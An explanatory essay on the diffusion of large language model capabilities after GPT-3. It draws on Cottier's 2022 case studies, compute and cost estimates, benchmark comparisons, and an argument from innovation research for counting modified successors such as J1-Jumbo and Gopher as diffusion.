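# Incremental research and the spread of AI capabilities

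## AI artifacts and how they pass between developers

Incremental research makes a relatively small change to an existing method and yields a comparable or better result. An early case built on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues, without releasing the trained model. In 2021 another company, AI21 Labs, used the training settings in that paper to build J1-Jumbo, which was nearly the same size but had fewer layers and a larger vocabulary. Both models averaged 66.7% on ten standard tests, according to the company's white paper, *Jurassic-1*, by Lieber, Sharir and colleagues.

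Ben Cottier named this practice incremental research in 2022, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier counted it as a form of diffusion. Diffusion occurs when an actor acquires an artifact, or its equivalent, that another actor already had. An artifact is any product of AI research that can pass to someone else, such as trained weights, code, a dataset or an algorithm. Because the definition includes equivalents, it covers AI21 Labs, which never held GPT-3 itself.

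### What goes into a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while J1-Jumbo has 256,000, some of which are whole phrases.

The architecture is the layout of the computation. GPT-3 and nearly all its successors are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets every position in the text draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses 12,288 numbers per token, while J1-Jumbo has 76 layers and uses 13,824. The layers multiply the numbers in these lists by values called parameters,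 or weights, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them has a complete copy of the model.

In a mixture of experts, only part of the network runs for each token. A layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of a single large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 256 experts in each such layer and uses nine at a time. Each token therefore passes through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (Raschka 2025, *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*).

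About 60% of the examples in GPT-3's training came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Books and Wikipedia supplied the rest. Much of the work was filtering, which cut 45 terabytes of raw Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell curated text from raw web text, favoured pages that resembled curated text, and removed near-duplicates.

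An optimizer then sets the weights. It takes a batch of text, measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. The developer chooses the hyperparameters, which include the size of the shifts (the learning rate) and the amount of text per batch. OpenAI used Adam, a common optimizer, with batches of 3.2 million tokens for the largest model. AI21 Labs reused OpenAI's batch size and learning rate for J1-Jumbo.

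Models are trained in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large, general body of text. The GPT-3 described in the 2020 paper went through only this stage. Developers now usually add fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

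### What developers disclose

In all of Cottier's case studies from the GPT-3 period, developers published the architecture, hyperparameters and details of the training process. They released training code, datasets and weights much less often. GPT-3's paper, for example, lists layers, widths and learning rates, the proportions of the data mixture and the exact settings for Adam, but anyone reproducing the model still had to collect and filter their own text. Cottier estimates that publishing every hyperparameter saves someone rebuilding such a model about 8% of the total compute cost, with a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 20%.

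Disclosure has since narrowed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure and found an average of about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages are not strictly comparable, since the 2025 edition has new questions and includes newcomers such as xAI, which scored 14. But Meta's own score also fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Training data and training compute are among the subjects companies disclose least about. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*).

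Developers that release a model's weights may also withhold details of how they trained it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let outsiders download flagship models but averaged only 30 on the same index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe.

### Training compute and compute multipliers

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. The usual estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, from text to prediction, costs about 2N operations for a model with N parameters. The backward pass works out how a change in each weight would alter the error, and costs about twice as much, 4N. Training on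 D tokens therefore takes

C = 6ND

operations. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that makes

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23, because they start from the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters. Their figure leaves out the attention operation, which typically accounted for less than a tenth of the total in models of that time. Researchers also differ over whether N should include the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them, while DeepMind's later Chinchilla study included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. In J1-Jumbo, these parameters make up 2% of the total, so the choice hardly matters for models of that size. In a mixture of experts, N should count only the parameters active for a token, which in DeepSeek-V3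 are about an eighteenth of the total.

The same calculation for J1-Jumbo, with 178 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. AI21 Labs could take its settings from OpenAI's paper, but it had to use about as much compute as OpenAI had.

A better method reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and the factor of that reduction is its compute multiplier. If an old recipe needs 3 × 10^23 FLOP to reach some level and a new one needs 10^23, the new recipe has a compute multiplier of 3. Cottier puts the gain from the Chinchilla study, which led developers to train smaller models on more text, at roughly 3. A developer can instead use the same compute as before and get a more capable model. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI draws the improvement as a sideways shift in the curve of capability against compute.

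Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret because one number combines the effects of many changes. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B after training on about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*. Architecture, data and training technique may all have contributed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, gathers three estimates of the yearly gain across the field, all between about threefold and fourfold.

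### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark for comparing models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPT-3 and J1-Jumbo had equal average scores across ten benchmarks, but they differed on some individual ones. GPT-3 did better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 75.9% to 73.5%. J1-Jumbo did better on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, by 62.8% to 57.4%, though RTE has only 277 items and the gap amounts to 15 of them.

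Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to capability. When Lieber and colleagues varied only the labels and line breaks around the questions in one science test, J1-Jumbo's score ranged from 47.5% to 49.7%. A difference of a point or two on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The best models come close to full marks, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. This makes it hard to compare a model from 2020 with one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one number per model. It compares benchmarks using models that have taken several of the same ones. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second is harder, and a statistical fit can use these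 differences to place all the benchmarks and models on one scale. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for a model with a given ECI.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and ten points should represent an equally large step anywhere on the scale. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. However, developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If they do, the index understates how far those models trail closed ones.

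### Mechanisms of diffusion

Cottier studied the first four mechanisms below. Cottier set aside leaks and espionage because they had played no visible part in the spread of GPT-3-like models by 2022. This list is more general, so it includes them, along with distillation.

- Open publication: making an artifact publicly available with its authors' permission. In 2022 the BigScience project let anyone download the weights of BLOOM, a model similar to GPT-3.
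- Replication: training a model from scratch with the same architecture as an existing one and matching its performance closely. Cottier's limit is a difference of 2% on the same benchmarks, which Meta's OPT-175B just met, with accuracy about 2% below GPT-3's on average over 14 benchmarks.
- Incremental research: making a relatively small change to an existing method and getting a comparable or better artifact. For Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, DeepMind took the transformer design of OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 and made two modifications, which Rae and colleagues (2021) describe in *Scaling Language Models*.
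- Multiple discovery: two actors' reaching the same result independently. Two laboratories might each find, without seeing the other's work, that larger models improve at a predictable rate.
- Leak: release of an artifact by someone who has access to it but no permission to release it. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, turned up on a public forum.
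- Theft: unauthorized copying of an artifact, as when an intruder takes the weight files from a company's servers.
- Distillation: training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer might put a million questions to a rival's paid service and train its own model on the answers.

Whether a model counts as a replication or as incremental research depends on its architecture as well as its scores. J1-Jumbo matched GPT-3's average score more closely than OPT-175B did, but it does not count as a replica because it has 76 layers. Cottier acknowledges that the 2% limit is somewhat arbitrary.

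In multiple discovery, unlike the other mechanisms, nothing passes from one actor to the other. It matters for judging the effect of publication, because a paper speeds up a rival very little if the rival was about to find the same thing anyway. Cottier guesses that without the relevant papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to find either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. The 90% interval is one to 18 months.

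The spread of some artifacts also speeds the spread of others. AI21 Labs built its training software on DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM, two openly available packages for training large models across many processors. Cottier calls it a diffusion cascade when a closed model spreads faster because related tools, data, smaller models and method details spread first.

### Why diffusion matters to forecasts

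Cottier was interested in transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Diffusion affects when such AI arrives, who leads in developing it, how far ahead the leader is, and how many developers are close enough to compete. Even the most advanced laboratory moves faster when others publish, because it is unlikely to find every useful idea first.

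A published method spares newcomers some of the research they would otherwise have to do. More developers can then get close to the frontier, which leaves the leader less time to spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. However, a company that can download or rent a good model has less reason to train its own. Cottier tentatively expected the first effect to outweigh the second under the publication habits of 2022.

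Forecasts of how AI capabilities spread depend on which mechanisms the forecaster counts. Cottier found that incremental research had produced nine GPT-3-like models before Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, and that their developers had made none of the weights widely available. A forecaster who looked only for published, leaked or stolen copies of GPT-3 would have missed all nine.

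## The case for counting modified successors as diffusion

Cottier could count these nine models as diffusion only because the deliberately vague definition covers anything that serves roughly the same function as the original. If the definition covered only copies, all nine would count as inventions of the companies that built them.

### The definition

The definition of incremental research that Rethink Priorities published has three parts, and each needs some explanation.

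The "relatively small change" refers to method, not size or cost. Cottier's examples include J1-Jumbo, which has a larger vocabulary than GPT-3; Chinchilla, which strikes a different balance between model size and training text; and Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, about three times as many. Tripling a model's size is expensive, but the procedure for building it stays much the same.

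The "existing method" requirement means the follower must draw on earlier results to some extent. Cottier judged case by case how much each model was based on a particular predecessor.

"Comparable or better" sets a minimum but no maximum. A model far better than the original still qualifies if the change in method was small.

Cottier's test for replication is stricter:

| | Replication | Incremental research |
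|---|---|---|
| Aim | To reproduce a particular model | To build on earlier work without reproducing it exactly |
| Architecture | Identical | May differ |
| Performance | Within two percentage points on the benchmarks both models have taken | Comparable or better, with no fixed margin |

### The argument

Cottier's reasons for including incremental research amount to an argument in four steps:

1. The effects of diffusion on risk and competition depend on who has a capability. It matters much less whether two developers hold the same weights.
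2. A team that can build a modified version of a model, with comparable results, could probably have built a copy.
3. Such a team usually prefers to change the method, because it wants to surpass the original or differ from it. The absence of copies is therefore poor evidence that nobody could make one.
4. A comparable modified model is thus evidence that the capability has spread to its developer.

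Cottier also counted modified successors because large models had become so expensive that few groups tried to replicate them. Cottier knew of only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3. Incremental research by well-funded developers supplied nine more cases, though Cottier treats these as weaker evidence than replications for judging who could copy a model and how soon.

The first step is more convincing for competition than for misuse. A company with its own GPT-3-like model can compete with OpenAI regardless of how many layers the model has. Misuse depends more on how many people can use a model, and incremental research gave access to very few. Cottier's estimates of core team size, which cover some of the models, total 73 people, while about 1,000 people (90% interval 200 to 3,000) could have qualified for access to the weights of OPT-175B, Meta's replica.

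The second step can fail if a team found a cheaper method but could not have afforded the compute for a copy. The team would still have a model as good as GPT-3, so the conclusion holds without the second step when someone can compare the two models directly. The step matters more when direct comparison is difficult, as with a model trained mainly on Chinese text, because the main evidence is then that the developer trained a model of similar design and scale.

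### Why teams change the method

Cottier suggests three motives for modifying a model instead of copying it. Developers want better results on tasks the original could already do, which makes the new model more useful or impressive. They may also want a model for other tasks or languages, such as Chinese. Finally, a result that looks new gets more attention, and conferences and journals are more likely to accept it.

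These motives are guesses, since Cottier got little information from the models' developers, apart from some who worked on Gopher, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B. The motives are plausible, though, especially for a company. By 2021 customers could already pay to use GPT-3 over the internet, so an exact copy would have given them little reason to switch.

The third motive, wanting the work to look new, also gives developers reason to emphasize in their papers what they changed and say less about what they kept. Some successors may therefore be closer to copies than they appear from their papers.

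### Re-invention in innovation studies

One objection to Cottier's classification is that AI21 Labs didn't copy anything. It chose its own number of layers, built its own vocabulary and trained its weights from scratch, which looks more like innovation than diffusion.

Social scientists who study how new practices spread ran into this problem in the 1970s. They had assumed that people either adopted an innovation unchanged or rejected it, and they treated any changes as noise. In *Re-invention in the innovation process*, Rice and Rogers (1980) examined such changes in Dial-A-Ride, a service in which small buses with flexible routes feed the regular bus lines. They argued that research on diffusion should include these changes, which they called re-invention.

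Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, defines re-invention as the degree to which users change an innovation as they adopt and implement it. Re-invention turned out to be common. Mental health agencies in California changed the innovation in 55 of 104 adoptions of new practices. In a national survey of American schools, 56% of adopters used only selected parts of a new programme, and 20% of adoptions involved large changes. Exact copying also happens, as when ten states adopted a 1931 California trade law with its three serious typographical errors included.

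If re-invention is a normal part of diffusion, the changes in J1-Jumbo do not rule out diffusion. But Rogers accepts that this blurs the line between adopting an idea and inventing one. Four schools that adopted "differentiated staffing", for example, received little more than the phrase, and their staff had to work out what it meant. The objection is similarly strong against counting a follower that learned from GPT-3 only that very large models work well, but weaker against counting AI21 Labs, which took specific training settings from OpenAI's paper.

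*What is being Reinvented?* (Bui, 2013) divides an innovation into ideas, objects and practices, any of which an adopter may change. For J1-Jumbo, the idea of training a very large transformer on general text came from earlier work, as did part of the practice, including the batch size and learning rate, but the object, a set of trained weights, was new.

In most of the cases in Rogers's book, unlike in AI, somebody was promoting the innovation. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-3's weights to itself. A closer parallel in the book is the wave of airplane hijackings that began in 1968. The hijackers had no direct contact with one another, but they could learn from detailed press reports which techniques had worked. When the authorities blocked one technique, later hijackers changed it. About 80% of the seventy hijackings between 1968 and 1970 succeeded. In late 1971 and 1972 the success rate fell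 to 29%, which Rogers attributes to an agreement by the American media to withhold details, though better countermeasures probably contributed. Even so, the case suggests that public accounts can be enough to spread a capability that nobody shares directly.

Rogers's explanations for re-invention overlap with Cottier's. Adopters change an innovation to suit their problems, much as a developer might build a model for another language. They also change it out of local pride, and sometimes the changes are only cosmetic. In a study of twelve city and county governments, programmers enjoyed modifying software more than transferring it from elsewhere, and officials stressed how unusual their versions were.

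### Whether the follower would have got there anyway

A follower might have built its model even if the leader had published nothing. The counterfactual test compares when the follower acquired the capability with when it would have done so without the leader's work.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply a test of this kind to misuse. They ask whether a would-be attacker would obtain a piece of knowledge even if it were not published, which they call "counterfactual possession". Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. The GPT-3 paper probably mattered more to a smaller company with good engineers than to DeepMind, which was already building larger language models.

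There is some evidence that other developers would soon have matched GPT-3 without its paper:

- Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws on January 23, 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. The laws implied that a much larger version of GPT-2 would be predictably better. Cottier thinks a laboratory that already had models of GPT-2's size could plausibly have reached GPT-3's scale in those four months, with two to prepare, one to train the model, and one to evaluate it and publish.
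- DeepMind had started earlier still. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that colleagues began scaling up language models soon after Irving joined in October 2019.
- Some people at OpenAI feared that another laboratory would publish first, though Cottier could not tell how well founded the fear was.

But the scaling laws also came from OpenAI, so a rival that relied on them would not have been working independently. Cottier therefore based the estimate on a scenario in which OpenAI had published neither paper.

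Other evidence suggests that GPT-3 made a difference. Irving also said that it gave DeepMind's work "an organizational push". No other developer announced a comparable model until Naver, a South Korean company, presented HyperClova in May 2021. Cottier considers a year more than enough time to build such a model, and infers that most of the projects probably began after GPT-3 appeared. Announcements are an imperfect guide, though, since DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 and published nothing about it for another year.

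GPT-3 also appeared earlier than past trends would have suggested. Cottier made three estimates of how long after May 2020 experts would have expected a model with that much training compute. The average trend gave 25 months, the upper range of the trend gave 2, and one researcher's remark that GPT-3 had moved other laboratories forward by about a year gave 12. With weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, the combined estimate is

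0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months,

with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months.

Cottier then reduced the figure to six months. Interest in large pretrained models had been growing since 2018, and Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. Cottier widened the interval to between 1 and 18 months because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

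Cottier uses the six-month figure both for how long anyone else would have taken to match GPT-3 and for how much time GPT-3 saved DeepMind and Google, but these need not be equal. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after GPT-3's publication, even with the push that Irving described. If GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, Gopher would otherwise have taken 13 months, until about June 2021. Unless another laboratory had matched GPT-3 sooner, a rival would then have taken about twice as long as Cottier's central estimate, though still within the interval.

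Whether a company would have developed a capability without the earlier publication matters more for some purposes than others. It makes no difference to a count of the companies that have the capability, since DeepMind had a GPT-3-like model in December 2020 whatever the cause. It matters a great deal when estimating the effect of publication. But focusing on it may mislead a researcher who is deciding whether to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not excuse a risky publication because another group will soon publish the same thing, since every group could make that excuse. They recommend asking what decision one would want the whole field to make.

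### Measuring "small" and "comparable"

Neither "small" nor "comparable" has an agreed measure, and Cottier's numerical limit for replication proved unreliable. OPT-175B qualified under it in 2022, but in January 2023 Cottier noted that the model was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall, a difference that the average across 14 benchmarks had not captured.

For incremental research, Cottier relied on a broader judgement of capability. He was generally about 80% confident about whether a model was worse than GPT-3, similar to it or better, partly because developers reported different benchmarks and some had trained their models mainly in languages other than English. Cottier therefore also used training compute as a rough substitute for capability. A model needed at least 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total, to count as GPT-3-like. GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research collective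 EleutherAI, did not qualify because it had used only 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Compute is only a loose guide to capability. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), differences between developers' own techniques can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. A follower could therefore pass Cottier's threshold and still have a much weaker model.

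Innovation researchers can measure how much an adopter changed an innovation by listing the elements of the standard version and counting how many the adopter altered. Rogers describes a study that did this for a computer-based planning tool in 53 local government agencies, about half of which had changed the tool to some degree. Rogers was unsure whether the method would work for every innovation, but expected that researchers could break most of them down into elements. Bui describes a variant in which researchers count only the core elements, those they believe make the innovation effective.

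Either count is easy to make for a language model whose developer publishes its design. But some changes matter much more than others, and replacing the attention mechanism and choosing a new batch size would each count as one change. Deciding in advance which elements are core reduces this problem. Researchers may disagree about the list, but their disagreements affect borderline cases most. J1-Jumbo would count as a small change on almost any reasonable list.

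### Successors that overtake the original

Followers sometimes end up ahead. DeepMind's Gopher was better than OpenAI's GPT-3, so calling the whole result diffusion would hide the advance DeepMind made.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of a more efficient method. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can achieve better performance with the same investment.

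The paper illustrates the two effects with three developers who have different budgets. The developer with the largest budget reaches a certain capability first. Further efficiency gains then allow the second to reach it, but by then the first has something better. More developers can therefore gain a given capability while the leader stays ahead.

A successor such as Gopher should be recorded as two events. DeepMind acquired the level of capability that OpenAI already had with GPT-3, which was diffusion, and also reached a higher level, which was an advance. If another company later matched Gopher with the help of DeepMind's paper, that higher level would have diffused too.

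The two events may also be connected. Cottier uses "leapfrogging" to describe a developer learning from a rival's result and then improving on it before the rival does. A developer with fewer resources overall can do this if it is stronger in some relevant area. Cottier contrasts this with "drafting", a term from racing, in which a developer stays close behind the leader to benefit from the leader's work. Some developers may draft deliberately because it is cheaper than being first.

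### A test for individual cases

A new model can reasonably count as diffusion through incremental research if it meets four conditions:

1. Prior possession: another developer already had a model at a stated level of capability.
2. Dependence: there is evidence that the follower drew on that developer's work, such as reused settings, shared code or statements by the people involved.
3. Small change: the follower kept most of the core elements of the method, according to a list fixed before the comparison.
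4. Comparable results: the new model is better than the original, or falls short by no more than a stated margin, on benchmarks that both have taken. These should include some that neither developer selected.

A modified successor counts as diffusion if it depends on the original work, makes only a small change to the method, and achieves comparable results. If it does not depend on the original, the case is multiple discovery. If the change is large, the follower has developed a substantially new method. If the results are not comparable, the capability has not yet spread, however similar the two designs are. Any improvement over the original is a separate advance. An estimate of the time saved can accompany the classification but does not affect it.

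J1-Jumbo, from AI21 Labs, is a clear case of a modified successor. OpenAI had presented GPT-3 the year before, and AI21 Labs took training settings from the GPT-3 paper. A simple list of core elements might include the type of network, the training objective, the approximate number of parameters, the amount of training text, the batch size, the learning rate, the balance of depth and width, and the vocabulary. AI21 Labs changed only the last two. The two models had the same average score on ten tests, although AI21 Labs chose which tests to report.

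Gopher is a more doubtful case. OpenAI had a model of GPT-3's level first, DeepMind's model was better, and Gopher used GPT-2's transformer design with two modifications. Gopher therefore meets the first, third and fourth conditions. Dependence is harder to judge because DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. DeepMind clearly drew on OpenAI's earlier design, so OpenAI's methods had spread. The main evidence that GPT-3 itself contributed is Irving's remark about the organizational push. This supports the view that GPT-3 led DeepMind to build Gopher sooner, but not that DeepMind would never have built such a model without it.

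## The models built after GPT-3

Cottier did the 2022 study during a fellowship at Rethink Priorities to find out who had built models like GPT-3, how long it took them and what they needed.

### How Cottier studied them

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research, mostly between April and August 2022. He built a database of nine models that he studied in detail: GPT-3, six others of similar or better capability, and two that were clearly weaker but interesting for other reasons. He also consulted about 30 people, roughly 17 with experience developing large language models and 13 who worked on AI governance.

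In a quicker survey of models published by September 1, 2022, Cottier identified 13 that he called "GPT-3-like", including GPT-3. The nine models that preceded OPT-175B come from this survey rather than the database. To qualify, a model had to meet the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, predict text one token at a time, and run its whole network for every token, which excludes mixtures of experts.

Cottier acknowledges the study's limits. Many of his estimates have ranges that span a factor of ten. He generalized from a few cases, all of them language models, and many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. It was also his first major project in AI governance, and the manager who reviewed all of it was not an expert in the subject.

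### The nine models before OPT-175B

| Model | Made public | Developer | Main changes | Result against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | Naver (South Korea) | Korean text and tokenizer; 204 billion parameters | Uncertain: Cottier was 50% confident that it was at least as capable |
| J1-Jumbo | August 2021 | AI21 Labs (Israel) | Fewer, wider layers; vocabulary five times as large | Equal average on ten tests |
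| LaMDA-PT | September 2021 | Google | 137 billion parameters | Probably worse |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion parameters; new data mixture | Better, often by about a point |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur (China) | Chinese text; fewer, wider layers; 245 billion parameters | Probably similar, judging by compute |
| Gopher | December 2021 | DeepMind | Two changes to the transformer; new dataset; 280 billion parameters | Better: 60.0% against 43.9% on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects |
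| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu (China) | Chinese text; a knowledge graph; a second training objective; 260 billion parameters | Probably similar, judging by compute |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | DeepMind | A quarter of Gopher's parameters, nearly five times its training text | Better |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Google | 540 billion parameters | Much better |

There is good evidence that five of these models perform comparably to GPT-3: J1-Jumbo, Megatron-Turing NLG, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. All five work mainly in English, so their developers could give them the same tests as GPT-3.

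DeepMind built Gopher with a simpler version of the step that keeps the numbers inside each layer at a steady scale. The model also encoded the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, which let researchers test it on longer texts than it had trained on. According to *Scaling Language Models*, Gopher beat the best earlier language model on 100 of 124 tasks, with the largest gains in reading comprehension and factual knowledge. It scored 23.7% in high-school mathematics, below the earlier best of 28.1%.

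Microsoft and Nvidia changed less, scaling the design of GPT-2 up to 530 billion parameters (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*). With 270 billion training tokens, that comes to 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.7 times GPT-3's total. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the model beat GPT-3 on each of seven tests, by 7.3 points on BoolQ but by less than 1.2 points on four of the others. Smith and colleagues warn that one of Gopher's most striking results, 71.6% on a reading exam where GPT-3 scored 46.8%, came from a different prompt format.

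LaMDA-PT is the weakest case. It seems to score lower on average than GPT-3 on tasks without worked examples, and Cottier thinks it is probably worse overall. It passes the compute threshold, but if Cottier is right about its performance, it does not meet his requirement that incremental research give a "comparable or better" result.

For the other three models, which work mainly in Korean or Chinese, Cottier relied largely on training compute, and the figures need some care.

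**HyperCLOVA.** Less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text was Korean. In *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) kept GPT-3's architecture, collected 560 billion tokens of mostly Korean text, and built a tokenizer that separates Korean word stems from the particles and endings attached to them. They describe versions with up to 82 billion parameters. Cottier had little more than a press release from which to estimate the training compute of the 204-billion-parameter version. Training it on the whole collection would have taken 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but another database listed 5.4 × 10^22, which is below the threshold. Cottier settled on 5 × 10^23. Naver trained the 82-billion-parameter version on up to 300 billion tokens. Training the larger version on the same amount of text would have taken 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, close to GPT-3's total.

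**Yuan 1.0.** For *Yuan 1.0*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) filtered about 850 terabytes of raw web text down to 5 terabytes of Chinese text. They chose 76 wide layers because a deeper model leaves processors idle for longer when its layers run on different machines. *YUAN 2.0* (2023), a later paper from the same company, describes Yuan 1.0's architecture as similar to GPT-3's. Cottier judged the model about as capable in Chinese as GPT-3 is in English, or slightly better, because Wu and colleagues reported 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days of training compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. But their figure counts eight operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six, because they repeated the forward pass during training to save memory. By the usual count, Yuan 1.0 used 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about 15% less than GPT-3.

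**ERNIE 3.0 Titan.** Baidu departed furthest from GPT-3's method. *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) describes Titan's 10-billion-parameter predecessor, which Baidu trained with both next-token prediction and a second method used for language understanding. The training data also included a knowledge graph, a structured collection of facts. Whether this counts as a small change is debatable. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) reports higher scores for Titan than for Yuan 1.0 on nine Chinese tests. However, the Yuan scores are those Wu and colleagues published for their 13-billion-parameter models, so they don't show how Titan compares with the full-sized Yuan.

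Cottier's count of nine therefore consists of five well-supported cases, three plausible ones and one model that was probably not as good as GPT-3.

### Chinchilla and the threefold saving

GPT-3, J1-Jumbo and Gopher were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, although Gopher is much larger than the other two. Developers at the time generally followed the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which favoured using extra compute to train a bigger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study led to a different conclusion. With roughly the compute it had used for Gopher, DeepMind trained a model with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. This model, Chinchilla, was clearly better than Gopher. The rule C = 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla.

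To estimate what this finding was worth, Cottier used a formula that DeepMind had fitted to its training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 is error that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows.

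For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00. The third term is about four times as large as the second, which means that GPT-3 was held back mainly by too little text. Cottier then looked for the combination of N and D that reaches the same loss with the least compute:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss | Training compute |
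|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 3.15 × 10^23 |
| Cheapest equivalent | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 0.14 | 0.17 | 2.00 | 1.05 × 10^23 |

The second model needs a third of the compute, so Cottier estimates a threefold saving. He calculates that a developer with its own hardware could do the final training run for about $290,000. A model with 15 billion parameters is also easier to train and cheaper to run.

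Cottier points out that models with the same loss can score differently on particular tasks. To support the estimate, he cites AlexaTM, a 20-billion-parameter model with roughly this balance of size and training text, which outperformed GPT-3 on some benchmarks.

DeepMind changed only two numbers in the recipe, but finding the right ones took a substantial research project. Once DeepMind published them, other developers could use them without repeating the research.

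### Time and cost

DeepMind had Gopher seven months after GPT-3's publication, Naver announced HyperCLOVA after 12 months, and AI21 Labs probably finished J1-Jumbo after about 13. Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful replica, after 23 months.

Google had the resources to progress faster. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google could have built a model equal to GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but might not have considered it a priority. Cottier concluded that OpenAI had paid the most attention to scaling up language models, DeepMind somewhat less, and Google the least.

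Waiting made the work much cheaper. Cottier compared GPT-3 with OPT-175B, which has the same number of parameters:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of final training run | $12 million (90% interval $5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute cost of whole project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
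| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

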